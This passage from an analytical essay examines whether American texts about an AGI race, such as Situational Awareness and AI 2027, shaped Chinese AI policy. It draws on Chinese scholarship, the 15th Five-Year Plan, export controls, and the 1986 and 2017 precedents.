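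The essay came out a month after the commission's report, but there is again no evidence of a link. Li Yan, the CICIR director who later rejected the comparison between Genesis and the Manhattan Project, had made the related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Li, 2024) that protecting national security in AI ultimately depends on building the capability to do so. Wang and Hu had expressed the same fear of backwardness years earlier.

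Military and intelligence analysts can also hear about American texts from civilian colleagues. Fudan University's AI governance centre reports that Tsinghua's CISS brought together nearly 30 experts in January 2026 to discuss AI and international security, including the militarisation of AI (CGAIG 2026). The experts included people from the National Defense University, CICIR, Peking University and Tongji University. A CISS researcher who had read *AI 2027* could have described it to an officer there, but it is unknown whether anyone did.

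### Qi Haotian on why this is not a security dilemma

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, writes that the Chinese and American militaries both fear falling behind and that neither wants to look weak. When one deploys a new system, he says, the other feels pressure and devotes equal or greater resources to catching up. He warns in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that the two countries could "win the race but lose security".

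Liu and Li (2024), of Shanghai International Studies University, similarly predicted that the American military's turn to AI would prompt other countries to make matching changes, and they advised China to watch closely and prepare. *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, a Chinese paper with an English abstract on Fudan's website, recommends both stronger Chinese capabilities in AI warfare and international rules to limit it. All of these scholars are concerned with the actions of the American armed forces rather than with American essays.

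Qi rejects the term "security dilemma" for the process he describes, though it resembles one, because neither Beijing nor Washington is satisfied with the status quo. In his view, each hopes to use the new technology to change the balance in its own favour, which makes their situation more dangerous than a security dilemma. His English text says that it is "not simply" one, while the Chinese version in the collection by Xiao and colleagues says that it is not one at all.

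Qi's objection challenges the self-fulfilling argument, because a self-fulfilling prophecy, as Merton defined it, starts out false. If China really is seeking a military advantage through AI, Americans who say so are right, and their writing did not make it true. Two governments in a security dilemma could relax if each could prove that it had no hostile plans. If Qi is right, reassurance would achieve less, because honest evidence about their aims would confirm some of their fears.

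Qi's governments are similar to the one in the worked example that valued dominance at 5 and mutual restraint at 4, and so raced whatever it believed about Washington. An American text could still affect how hard it raced. With those payoffs, racing is worth 5 − 3*p* and holding back is worth 4 − 4*p*, where *p* is Beijing's estimate of the chance that the United States races. Beijing would give up at most the difference, 1 + *p*, to race. If a text raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.43, that limit rises from 1.2 to 1.43, or by about a fifth. This fits Qi's claim that each side matches or exceeds what the other puts in.

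He offers little evidence about either government's motives. For China, he cites the goals of largely completing the PLA's modernisation by 2035 and making it a world-class force by mid-century, which imply a change in the military balance. For the United States, he says that Washington wants to preserve its advantages, which sounds more like satisfaction with the status quo. Zeng, who does call the situation a security dilemma, found Chinese authors mainly concerned with catching up. But a country that is behind acts in much the same way whether it wants parity or dominance, so articles from before 2023 don't show which scholar is right.

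Qi's most serious worry is about nuclear weapons. He writes that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and that the weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons before losing them. Aschenbrenner raised a similar possibility, but Qi bases his argument on advances in surveillance and weapons, and doesn't mention Aschenbrenner or AGI. Only the Chinese version says that promises not to use nuclear weapons first would help keep the balance stable.

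Qi writes about military AI in general, so his argument leaves part of the self-fulfilling claim intact. Better drones and faster targeting can give a country an advantage without AGI, and a government may want them while doubting that AGI is possible. China can therefore be competing in military AI without racing to AGI. American writing could still help to cause a race to AGI if it convinced Chinese officers that AGI would decide the military competition they were already in.

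## What Beijing's plans and officials say about AGI

Five-year plans and leaders' speeches are better evidence of Beijing's aims than the worries about AGI that scholars and officers publish, because the plans and speeches guide budgets and set officials' priorities. By late 2026 Beijing had begun to describe AGI as something to explore, but its targets were still about using AI in the economy. How much this mention of AGI matters depends partly on how one translates 通用人工智能.

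### Two meanings of one term

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, combines 通用 ("general" or "general-purpose") with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence"). In the English phrase "artificial general intelligence", "general" describes the intelligence, which invites comparison with a human mind. The Chinese term puts "general" first, so it can describe any AI with many uses. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, a CSET report, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents that use the term. They concluded that it refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might be less able than people, about as able, or more able. They preferred to translate it as "general AI".

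A translator can look for clues to what an author means by 通用人工智能. Some authors define the term, as the *PLA Daily* did in its editor's note to Rong and Hu's article. Others use it alongside 通用大模型 ("general-purpose large models", the systems behind chatbots such as DeepSeek's), in which case it probably means something more ambitious. The verb can also help, since an official would normally ask companies to deploy a technology that exists and to explore one that does not. If there are no clues, "general AI" at least keeps the ambiguity.

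### From the 2017 plan to "AI+"

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks that when Beijing used the term 通用人工智能 that year, foreigners could safely read it as general-purpose AI. Qian argues in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that this is no longer true.

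Hannas and colleagues at CSET see a larger ambition in the 2017 plan. They point to its goal of a "first mover advantage" (先发优势), which they think implies an ever-widening lead because they expect AI to help build better AI. If they are right, something like a decisive strategic advantage was an official Chinese aim seven years before *Situational Awareness*. But the phrase is also an ordinary business term for the benefits of entering a market early. The idea that AI will help build better AI is their own explanation, and they do not quote the plan as saying it.

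The Politburo briefly mentioned 通用人工智能 at a meeting in 2023. The next important statement by a top leader came on 21 January 2025, the day Rong and Hu's article appeared, when Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is China's top science and technology official and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. According to Concordia AI, he warned of "disorderly competition" in AI and called it a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. He said China "will not engage in reckless international competition".

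Ding was addressing foreigners, and his warning fit China's long-running complaints about American export controls, so it is weak evidence of what the leadership privately planned. But Concordia AI notes that officials had not applied either phrase to international AI competition before. They had rarely called a specific risk a "gray rhino", and when they did so in finance, the government had tended to act as well. A month after the speech, a revised national emergency plan listed AI safety alongside animal epidemics among the risks to monitor.

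However, Ding did not promise that China would develop AI slowly. He argued for safety by comparing it to a car's brakes, without which a driver cannot accelerate with confidence. By that reasoning, safety measures may let China develop AI faster.

In August 2025 the State Council's "AI+" plan set adoption targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. Officials could meet these targets with models far short of AGI.

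### One phrase in the Five-Year Plan

The government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In a passage on AI research, the plan says China will "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* translates the term as "general artificial intelligence", while Qian uses "Artificial General Intelligence". In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI". She thinks the Chinese term describes how many uses a tool has, whereas American definitions stress likeness to human intelligence.

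The context suggests that the plan means something more ambitious than a versatile chatbot. Qian points out that its next sentence deals separately with general-purpose large models. China already had many of these by March 2026, so its officials did not need to explore a path to them. They may still have meant AI that is broadly capable, as Hannas and colleagues define it, but does not necessarily match the human mind. Costigan herself takes the word "pathways" to mean that the goal is some years away.

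The sources disagree about whether the phrase was new. Trivium China calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls it the first in such a document since the Politburo's mention in 2023, and Qian says Beijing used the Chinese term in 2017. A remark at a Politburo meeting is not a policy document in the same sense as a five-year plan, and the term could have had its weaker meaning in 2017. Trivium China is right only if one excludes both earlier uses for these reasons, and the term itself was certainly not new to Beijing.

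The phrase is a very small part of the plan. Concordia AI counts 30 mentions of AI, and the economist Martin Chorzempa, writing for DigiChina, counts 52, up from six in the previous plan. According to Costigan, only one mention comes close to AGI. The plan gives no date for it, and the premier's annual report for 2026, which sets tasks for the year, does not mention AGI. By contrast, the head of the state planning agency has projected that AI-related industries will produce more than 10 trillion yuan of output by 2030.

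The plan's only examples of AI risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. These would be strange choices if its drafters expected machines to surpass people within five years.

The plan does use the language of a race. Chorzempa quotes the phrases "fierce international competition" and "the strategic initiative", which the plan wants China to win, and thinks its approach is strikingly similar to that of the White House's AI plan. But the call for "extraordinary measures", some of the plan's strongest wording, is about relying less on foreign technology in fields such as chips, machine tools and basic software. A foreign reader could easily mistake this for urgency about AGI.

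### The dispute over Beijing's aim

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks that Beijing is mainly pursuing diffusion, or spreading the use of AI through the economy. In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, February 2026), he argued that Chinese developers were competing to make models more efficient, get more people to use them, and build AI into machines such as robots and cars. In April he told a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve many industries and services (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

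Chan's figures show that China is far from an all-out race. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan compares only one Chinese programme to the Manhattan Project, the country's effort to make its own chips.

Matthew Johnson disagrees, arguing in an October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation that AGI has "quietly become central" to Beijing's AI strategy. He can point to laboratories such as BIGAI, a state-backed institute with AGI in its name.

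Researchers at CSET have long thought that China genuinely aims to build general AI. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues described work at about 30 Chinese organisations on machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, and concluded that China saw this research as progress toward general AI. They neither predicted human-level machines nor ruled them out, and thought the results would be just as important either way.

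These views conflict less than they seem to. Chan describes what ministries want from the whole economy, while Johnson and the CSET paper emphasise research at particular laboratories. A government could put most of its effort into diffusion and still fund AGI research as a long shot.

Chan attributes China's approach partly to a shortage of chips and capital, so low spending is poor evidence that its leaders do not want AGI. They might pursue it if they had more of both. His case would be much stronger if China had plenty of advanced chips and still gave priority to adoption.

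Qian's view falls between the two and seems to fit the evidence best. It describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for convinced that AGI will soon change everything. In this account, the push for AGI comes from researchers rather than the leadership. Scientists who want to build AGI present it as a means to the government's economic goals, and state-backed laboratories use the "AI+" plan to justify AGI research.

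Qian's most direct example of their influence is Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng uses "AGI" to mean machines that, besides processing data, sense their physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust. But without the text of the lecture, the example shows only that someone interested in AGI had access to the leadership.

Qian also warns against judging China's ambitions by how often the term "AGI" appears. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that a system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. This resembles the American idea of AI that builds better AI, but the institute described the work in terms of agents and the goals of "AI+". A Chinese laboratory could therefore make progress toward what Americans call AGI without using the term. Another might use the term mainly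 to attract funding.

Local officials have little reason to put AGI first. Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. A robot factory that opens next year helps with all of these, while AGI might arrive long after an official has moved to another post.

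### Companies that name AGI as their goal

Some Chinese company leaders are much more open about wanting AGI. According to Qian, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said his laboratory was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and coding, natural language, and systems that handle text, images and other inputs. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), describes building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from the results of its actions. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that AI must learn from the physical world to keep improving itself, because existing data contains only what people have already expressed.

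Business leaders have commercial reasons to talk this way. Zhang gave his interview shortly before Zhipu's stock market listing, when an exciting goal was useful. Other business leaders disagree. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China's focus is on using AI to solve practical problems. Kyle Chan treats the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions, whereas Qian finds that a growing number of companies and research institutes share their goal.

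These companies may mean something different by AGI than the American essayists do. Alvin Wang Graylin, who spoke to developers at the Shanghai conference, reports that Chinese laboratories define it as "smart enough to do human work" and consider it one long-term goal among several. That is still a very ambitious goal, and close to the usual definition of AGI. But a company can want to automate human work for profit without believing that the first to do so will dominate the world.

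The companies' goals are not government policy, but the two are becoming harder to separate. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends on expected state support. Central and local governments want shares in other AI startups, although companies that hope to expand abroad often resist.

The Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects, as Ben Murphy of CSET explains in the DigiChina collection. A company could therefore use public money to pursue AGI without an order from Beijing. If the company seemed likely to succeed, the government could later adopt AGI as its own goal.

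### Official statements since July 2026

National officials continued to emphasise applications in the second half of 2026. On 7 July an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, set out five priorities for the AI industry up to 2030, including homegrown technology and uses with high economic value. Yicai, a business news service, does not mention AGI in its summary of the priorities. In November the agency told state television that practical applications would drive innovation, starting with dangerous or dirty work such as mining and disaster relief.

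The industry ministry gave a similar message in August, but its research priorities were more ambitious. According to Xinhua, they included brain-inspired AI and "world models", which predict how an environment will respond to an action. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading state-affiliated laboratory, expects world models to become the main path to AGI. The ministry is thus supporting a possible route to AGI without naming AGI as the goal.

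Local plans show a similar mixture. The newspaper Securities Daily reported in September that Chongqing, Hubei and Guangxi were focusing on uses such as manufacturing and finance. The city of Beijing, which helps fund BIGAI, wanted to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of the next generation of AI by exploring new kinds of models. Local plans do not commit the national leadership, though they can fund a lot of research.

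At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping praised open-source AI and the "AI+" plan, and said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). The full Chinese text does not use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI). But Xi asked how people should live with machines that have begun to think, and said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve measures to prevent loss of control. He seems to take the possibility of very capable AI seriously without making it a national goal, at least when speaking to foreign guests.

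### Limits on exporting Chinese models

AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, described meetings between Chinese officials and technology companies about limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones. But at the conference later that month, laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing their models openly. He thought the leaders might not know of the policy, officials might disagree about it, or the planned restrictions might be narrow.

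The proposal that followed supports the last explanation. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of export controls that included 23 AI technologies. Chan Ho-Him (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, reports that the list would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for national defence. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities could also face restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

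The exemptions are broad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps, and technology already released to the public would not need permission. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. Later in October, Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, citing state media, that the two companies could take their models abroad.

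A government might keep its best AI models at home to win a race to AGI or for more ordinary reasons. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself, and to keep AI under human control. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the draft revision as routine and not directed at any country. The draft also covers solar panels and gene therapy, fields unrelated to AGI in which China has valuable technology to protect.

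The size limit suggests that Beijing has come to see its largest models as strategically important. This is somewhat at odds with Xi's speech in July, in which he urged governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far in AI.

### The forecast for mid-2026

*AI 2027* predicted that China would "wake up" in mid-2026, when its leader would begin to nationalise AI research and gather chips at one guarded site. It was roughly right about the technology, putting the leading Chinese company about six months behind its American rival. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were several months or more behind. The government has also taken a stake in DeepSeek, and Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina collection that the Five-Year Plan includes exploring very large computing clusters.

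But there is no public sign of the nationalisation or the central site. Chinese companies still compete, and according to Graylin they train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia chips they access through partners abroad. A government gathering its computing power for a national AGI project would probably not leave so much of it in other countries.

A secret programme would not appear in a five-year plan or a ministry briefing, but one as large as the scenario's would be hard to hide because it would take researchers and chips from companies whose staff regularly meet foreigners. A smaller project at a military institute could escape notice much more easily. So could a decision by Xi to prepare for a race and start it only if the United States seemed close to AGI.

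## Whether American words or American actions moved Chinese policy

The Five-Year Plan's promise to explore paths to AGI came 21 months after *Situational Awareness*, which is the order we would expect if American writing about a race helped to cause one. But in that time Washington also tightened its chip controls, DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones, and American companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Any of these could have influenced Beijing more than the essay did.

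Four kinds of evidence would help to show that a text influenced a Chinese decision. Timing is the easiest to check, because a text cannot cause a decision that officials made before it appeared. Chinese documents might cite the text, or repeat an idea that could hardly have come from elsewhere. People who took part in the decision might testify that the text mattered. The decision might also have features that rival causes do not explain. This last kind is the most useful, because it addresses Biggs's question of what would have happened if people had believed something else.

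All of this evidence can mislead. Officials can borrow the format of a foreign plan without feeling threatened by it. Scientists who want money have a reason to cite a foreign danger even if they made up their minds years before. People also remember one dramatic event more easily than ten years of committee meetings.

The kind of event that changed Chinese policy also matters. A funded programme is better evidence of American plans than an essay, as in the worked example, and a public demonstration of a working machine is evidence about the technology itself. Far more is known about how Beijing reached two earlier decisions, in 1986 and 2017, so they are useful for comparison.

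### The letter to Deng Xiaoping

On 23 March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. Although the speech did not mention China, Chinese agencies and research institutes began meeting to discuss how to respond, according to *A Place for One's Mat*, a history of China's space programme by Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis. Some scientists argued that the "real objective" of missile defence was to advance American technology and the American economy.

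For almost three years, one camp of experts argued for a national push into high technology, while another argued for modest projects with quick results until China was richer. Neither side won, so the modest projects continued.

On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists, all veterans of the nuclear weapons programme, bypassed the bureaucracy and sent a proposal to Deng Xiaoping through his son-in-law, who had once shared an office with one of them, Wang Daheng. Their one-paragraph cover letter mentioned the "Star Wars Plan" and the reactions it would provoke in every country. Two days later Deng told Premier Zhao Ziyang to gather experts and decide without delay.

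Some 200 experts then spent four months on a plan. Wang Ganchang, another of the scientists, suggested a budget of 10 million yuan. In November the State Council authorised 10 billion yuan, equal to about half of that year's defence budget. The programme became known as 863, after the year and month of the letter.

The evidence that SDI influenced this decision is strong. The debate began right after the speech, the letter named the American programme, and two of its signatories published their reasons soon afterwards.

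SDI was only one of the causes. In *863计划* ("The 863 Programme"), Liu Zhaohui (2019) lists it beside a ten-year Japanese science policy and Europe's Eureka research programme, which was itself partly a response to SDI. Liu also summarises the scientists' argument that money cannot buy real high technology, and that a country that starts late will struggle to recover. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, by China's Ministry of Science and Technology, cites only the "global challenges of new technology revolution and competition" as the motive.

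Chinese leaders had learned from their own experience, before Reagan took office, that they could not buy the best technology. In the late 1970s Deng tried to buy a communications satellite from the United States, and the talks failed. Kulacki and Lewis write that this helped to convince Chinese leaders that they would never get truly advanced space technology from abroad.

SDI was more than a speech, because Reagan could order the research and Congress paid for it. But in 1986 it was far from a working shield. China therefore responded to a funded research program without waiting to see whether it would succeed.

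China responded by developing technologies with both military and civilian uses, rather than racing to build the same thing. Deng chose such technologies in April 1986 to settle a dispute between military and civilian planners, and he put civilian uses first. The final plan covered seven areas, including life sciences, energy and new materials. Human spaceflight, one of its best-known results, did not get approval until September 1992, after opponents had argued that the American and Soviet programmes had not produced the expected returns.

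This precedent partly supports the self-fulfilling argument, because an American announcement started a Chinese debate that ended in a large programme. But three years of debate had not settled the matter. The programme also needed four respected scientists, a family connection and a leader willing to overrule his own cautious policy. An American essay about AGI would probably need similar help to change Chinese policy.

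### AlphaGo and the White House reports

A more famous story traces China's national AI plan of July 2017 to AlphaGo's victories at Go. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, reports that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* reports that two professors told the New York Times the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. Both accounts seem to come from the same newspaper article, which did not name the professors, so they count as one piece of testimony.

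The dates, most of them from Ding, show how much happened between AlphaGo's victory and the plan:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol of South Korea by four games to one |
| April 2016 | Chinese ministries publish a robotics plan that includes AI, and military researchers hold a workshop on AlphaGo |
| July 2016 | Beijing announces 15 science "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI |
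| October 2016 | The Obama White House publishes the first of three reports on AI |
| February 2017 | Beijing adds "AI 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the Chinese world number one |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the national AI plan |

The investor Kai-Fu Lee calls the match against Ke Jie a "Sputnik moment". That match cannot have started the policy, because AI had become a megaproject three months earlier. The match against Lee Sedol is a better candidate, and the military workshop a month later shows that it quickly got the armed forces' attention. Yet four months after that match, AI was still not on the list of megaprojects.

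Beijing added AI 2.0 to its major science and technology projects after the American reports came out, which might suggest that the reports mattered more than AlphaGo's victory. But the project began as a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering, and such proposals take time to write and approve, so the dates fit either cause, or both.

The reports do seem to have influenced the contents of the Chinese plan. In *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Zeng notes that other analysts found similarities between the American and Chinese documents, from main goals to detailed recommendations. Ding also quotes a Chinese book, written partly by researchers at an institute under the industry ministry, as saying that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy.

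Beijing could have borrowed the format of the Obama reports without feeling threatened. The reports dealt with research, regulation and jobs, and did not call for a race with China. Ding suggests that they may have served as a template, but warns that even this conclusion could be mirror-imaging.

Chinese authors gave mainly domestic reasons for a national programme. The engineer Yunhe Pan, one of the most prominent Chinese advocates of a national AI programme, wrote in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016) that AlphaGo had raised expectations, but he based his argument on the spread of sensors and data and on demand from factories, hospitals and cities. He noted that more than 330 Chinese cities were trying to become "intelligent". He also thought machines were unlikely to surpass people's general intelligence within 60 years, so he was not trying to win a race to AGI.

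The plan's opening section, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), does not name the United States or AlphaGo. The State Council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a national strategy, and that China had to seize the initiative. It also wanted AI to drive economic growth, help with an ageing population and maintain social stability. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, also from DigiChina, argues that Beijing was concentrating on domestic social problems, such as the cost of healthcare.

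Much of the plan would probably have existed anyway. Ding traces its approach to a 2006 science plan that created the megaproject system. Chinese companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council issued the plan. AlphaGo and the White House reports may have made the plan more ambitious, or brought it forward. Ding concludes that economic benefit was the main immediate reason for China's interest in AI.

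### Export controls and other causes since 2022

The rival causes are even stronger for Chinese decisions since 2022. In October of that year, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Washington expanded the controls in 2023 and 2024, and in April 2025 it banned exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy the earlier rules. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes how Beijing retaliated with limits on critical minerals and rare earths.

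China's effort to make its own chips follows directly from these controls, so it is very weak evidence that American essays influenced policy. A decision to gather most of the country's computing power for one giant model would be stronger evidence, because chip controls alone do not require it.

The controls may not have made China stronger. The physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu heard from people in China that the controls had helped Chinese chip companies by forcing them to coordinate. Cai Cuihong, however, told Guancha in August 2026 that such an effect was possible but not automatic. She expects higher costs at first, then more use of Chinese substitutes, and a leap in capability only after a long process, if at all. She warns that American pressure could make the gap permanent if Chinese companies merely duplicate one another's work.

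ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 (AGI) in 2023. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* did not appear until 2024, so it could not have introduced the term to China's top leaders. ChatGPT is a more plausible reason for the Politburo's interest, since anyone could see what it did.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave Beijing a different reason to act, because it suggested that Chinese companies could compete near the frontier. That may encourage a government as much as fear does. The Politburo held its study session on AI three months later. *AI 2027* came out only 22 days before the session, which left very little time for it to prompt a lecture to the country's top leaders.

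American spending on data centres and the abilities that AI systems showed in 2026 could both alarm Beijing without any essay to explain them. When the commerce ministry proposed limits on exporting Chinese models that October, it cited AI that writes malicious software by itself as one reason. That links one policy to an AI ability, but it is much harder to say how far spending or new abilities have changed Beijing's view of AGI, because the same months also brought new controls, new Chinese models and a new Five-Year Plan.

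### How the narrative helped to produce the controls

The export controls, rather than the race narrative, could explain changes in Chinese policy, but the narrative also helped to produce the controls. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted chips partly because of a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. A commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. Several people from research institutes concerned with such risks then took jobs in the White House.

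The Cairo Review traces the controls to two ideas. The first was "compute governance", the proposal to control AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Its early supporters worried about misuse by anyone, and the focus narrowed to China only later. The second was that the United States could use its hold on a few "choke point" technologies to slow a rival.

Both accounts come from critics of American policy. The Transformer article draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the race a dangerous fiction, so it does not independently confirm his argument. The first controls came 20 months before Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, so neither that essay nor the later *AI 2027* can have influenced them, though older versions of the narrative may have.

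The recent texts could have influenced later controls. Transformer reports that ideas about imminent AGI and decisive advantage became popular in Washington after ChatGPT, and counts *Situational Awareness* among the essays that promoted them. It does not identify a rule that an official wrote or tightened because of the essay. To show that the essay affected China through American policy, someone would have to find such a rule and then show that Beijing reacted to it.

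American words and actions sometimes conflict, which gives researchers a chance to separate their effects. Under Trump, officials kept talking about a race while some of them dismissed AGI. The White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction". In the same month of 2025, the government published a plan to dominate AI and let Nvidia resume some chip sales to China. If Chinese policy had then reflected more alarm, the words would be a likelier cause than the chip decision. But one such month would be weak evidence, because Chinese policies take far longer than that to write.

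The one piece of testimony about the words themselves comes from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at New America, was attending when the White House released the plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules.

This remark supports the worry about the race narrative, because it describes an American text weakening the Chinese side that favours caution. But Sacks reported it without naming the speaker. The speaker also made the remark within days of the plan's release, before anyone could have seen its effect on policy, and was talking about an official plan, not a private essay.

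### The view that China follows proven results

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous American writer on AI, argues that forecasts hardly affect Chinese policy. Larks (2024) reposted the argument on a forum in November as *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. In this account, China sees no need to gamble on AGI because it expects to catch up within a few years of any breakthrough and then produce the technology more cheaply. Chinese companies would then earn the profits, even if American companies got the credit for the breakthrough.

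Gwern gives a reason for this caution in *The State of Chinese AI*. Chinese laboratories mostly copy what Western laboratories have already done, because the first success shows that the money will not be wasted. Few managers or officials want to risk billions on an unproven idea without clear support from the top.

If Gwern is right, China would start racing in response to an American AGI, not to *AI 2027*. Gwern imagines that when the United States shows off such a system, Xi realises his mistake, declares a national emergency and orders China to build its own within a year. Better writing would do little to prevent this. Americans could avoid it only by not building AGI, keeping it secret or reaching an agreement first.

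Gwern's main evidence was weak. It came from Steve Hsu's account of conversations in China, which Gwern took to mean that nobody there was investing in a race. Hsu corrected this in a reply, saying that the government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, including AGI. He said the "quiet confidence" he had noticed was a belief that China would not fall far behind, rather than a lack of interest. Hsu gave few details, so his version is hard to check too.

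Gwern admitted not knowing Chinese and not believing the argument very strongly, and proposed to test it by whether people 18 months later would be using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly better than any Western one. People were not doing so 18 months later, and in August 2026 Cai noted that the developers of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, acknowledged that it was still behind the best American systems. But DeepSeek's success came only two months after Gwern's thread, and a commenter on *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* wrote that people had been mistaken to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter.

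The precedents support part of Gwern's view. Chinese interest rose quickly after AlphaGo, which was a proven result. But SDI was unproven, and it still helped bring about a 10-billion-yuan programme. Even then, the scientists proposed tracking (跟踪) foreign high technology, and China spread its money over seven fields instead of betting on a missile shield. A foreign ambition can thus lead Beijing to try to keep up in general, but Beijing seems to require proof that a specific, expensive project will work before it commits to one.

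The best reply to Gwern is that readers use texts to interpret actions. A large American data centre might be meant to run chatbots or to build AGI. A chip ban might be meant to protect American companies, slow China's army or help secure permanent dominance. An analyst in Beijing who has read Aschenbrenner's essay may choose the most alarming explanation, even if the essay would have had no effect without the data centre or the ban.

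The worked example shows how this could happen. In it, Beijing races once it puts the chance of an American race above 1/3. Suppose its estimate starts at 0.2, and Washington then announces a chip ban that is 1.8 times as likely if the United States is racing as if it is not. The estimate rises to 0.31, and Beijing still holds back. An essay that is only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the United States is racing then raises the estimate to 0.35, so Beijing races, although neither the ban nor the essay would have been enough alone.

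An analyst can count the essay and the ban as separate signs of a race only if the essay adds new information. If American officials imposed the ban because they had read the essay, or the essayist wrote to defend the ban, the analyst is counting some of the same evidence twice.

Chinese analysts have also reached alarming interpretations of American policy without relying on American essays. In the 1980s, some read a missile defence programme as a plan for economic superiority. More recently, Lu Chuanying concluded that the American system was heading for AGI, partly on the basis of official documents that do not mention AGI. The essays may therefore matter most to readers who know less about the United States and have no interpretation of their own.

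### How the recent texts fare

The timing of the American essays and Chinese plans from 2024 to 2026 gives mixed evidence of influence. The Five-Year Plan's phrase about AGI came after *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 also came after them, but Transformer points out that it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. If the essays had alarmed the leadership by then, its main AI policy that summer would probably have shown some sign of it.

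Chinese policy also shows little sign of the essays' more distinctive ideas, such as the central computing site in *AI 2027*. The phrase in the Five-Year Plan is too general to trace to a particular source. It could just as well be a response to ChatGPT and to lobbying by Chinese scientists.

Apart from the remark in Shanghai, the nearest thing to testimony comes from an essay in the Cairo Review, whose author attended a closed-door meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China presented its new AI safety body. The author judges that officials in Beijing certainly know the race narrative but have probably not thought through its implications. If so, the narrative has reached at least some officials without yet changing what they do. The author does not say which officials know it or how they learned of it.

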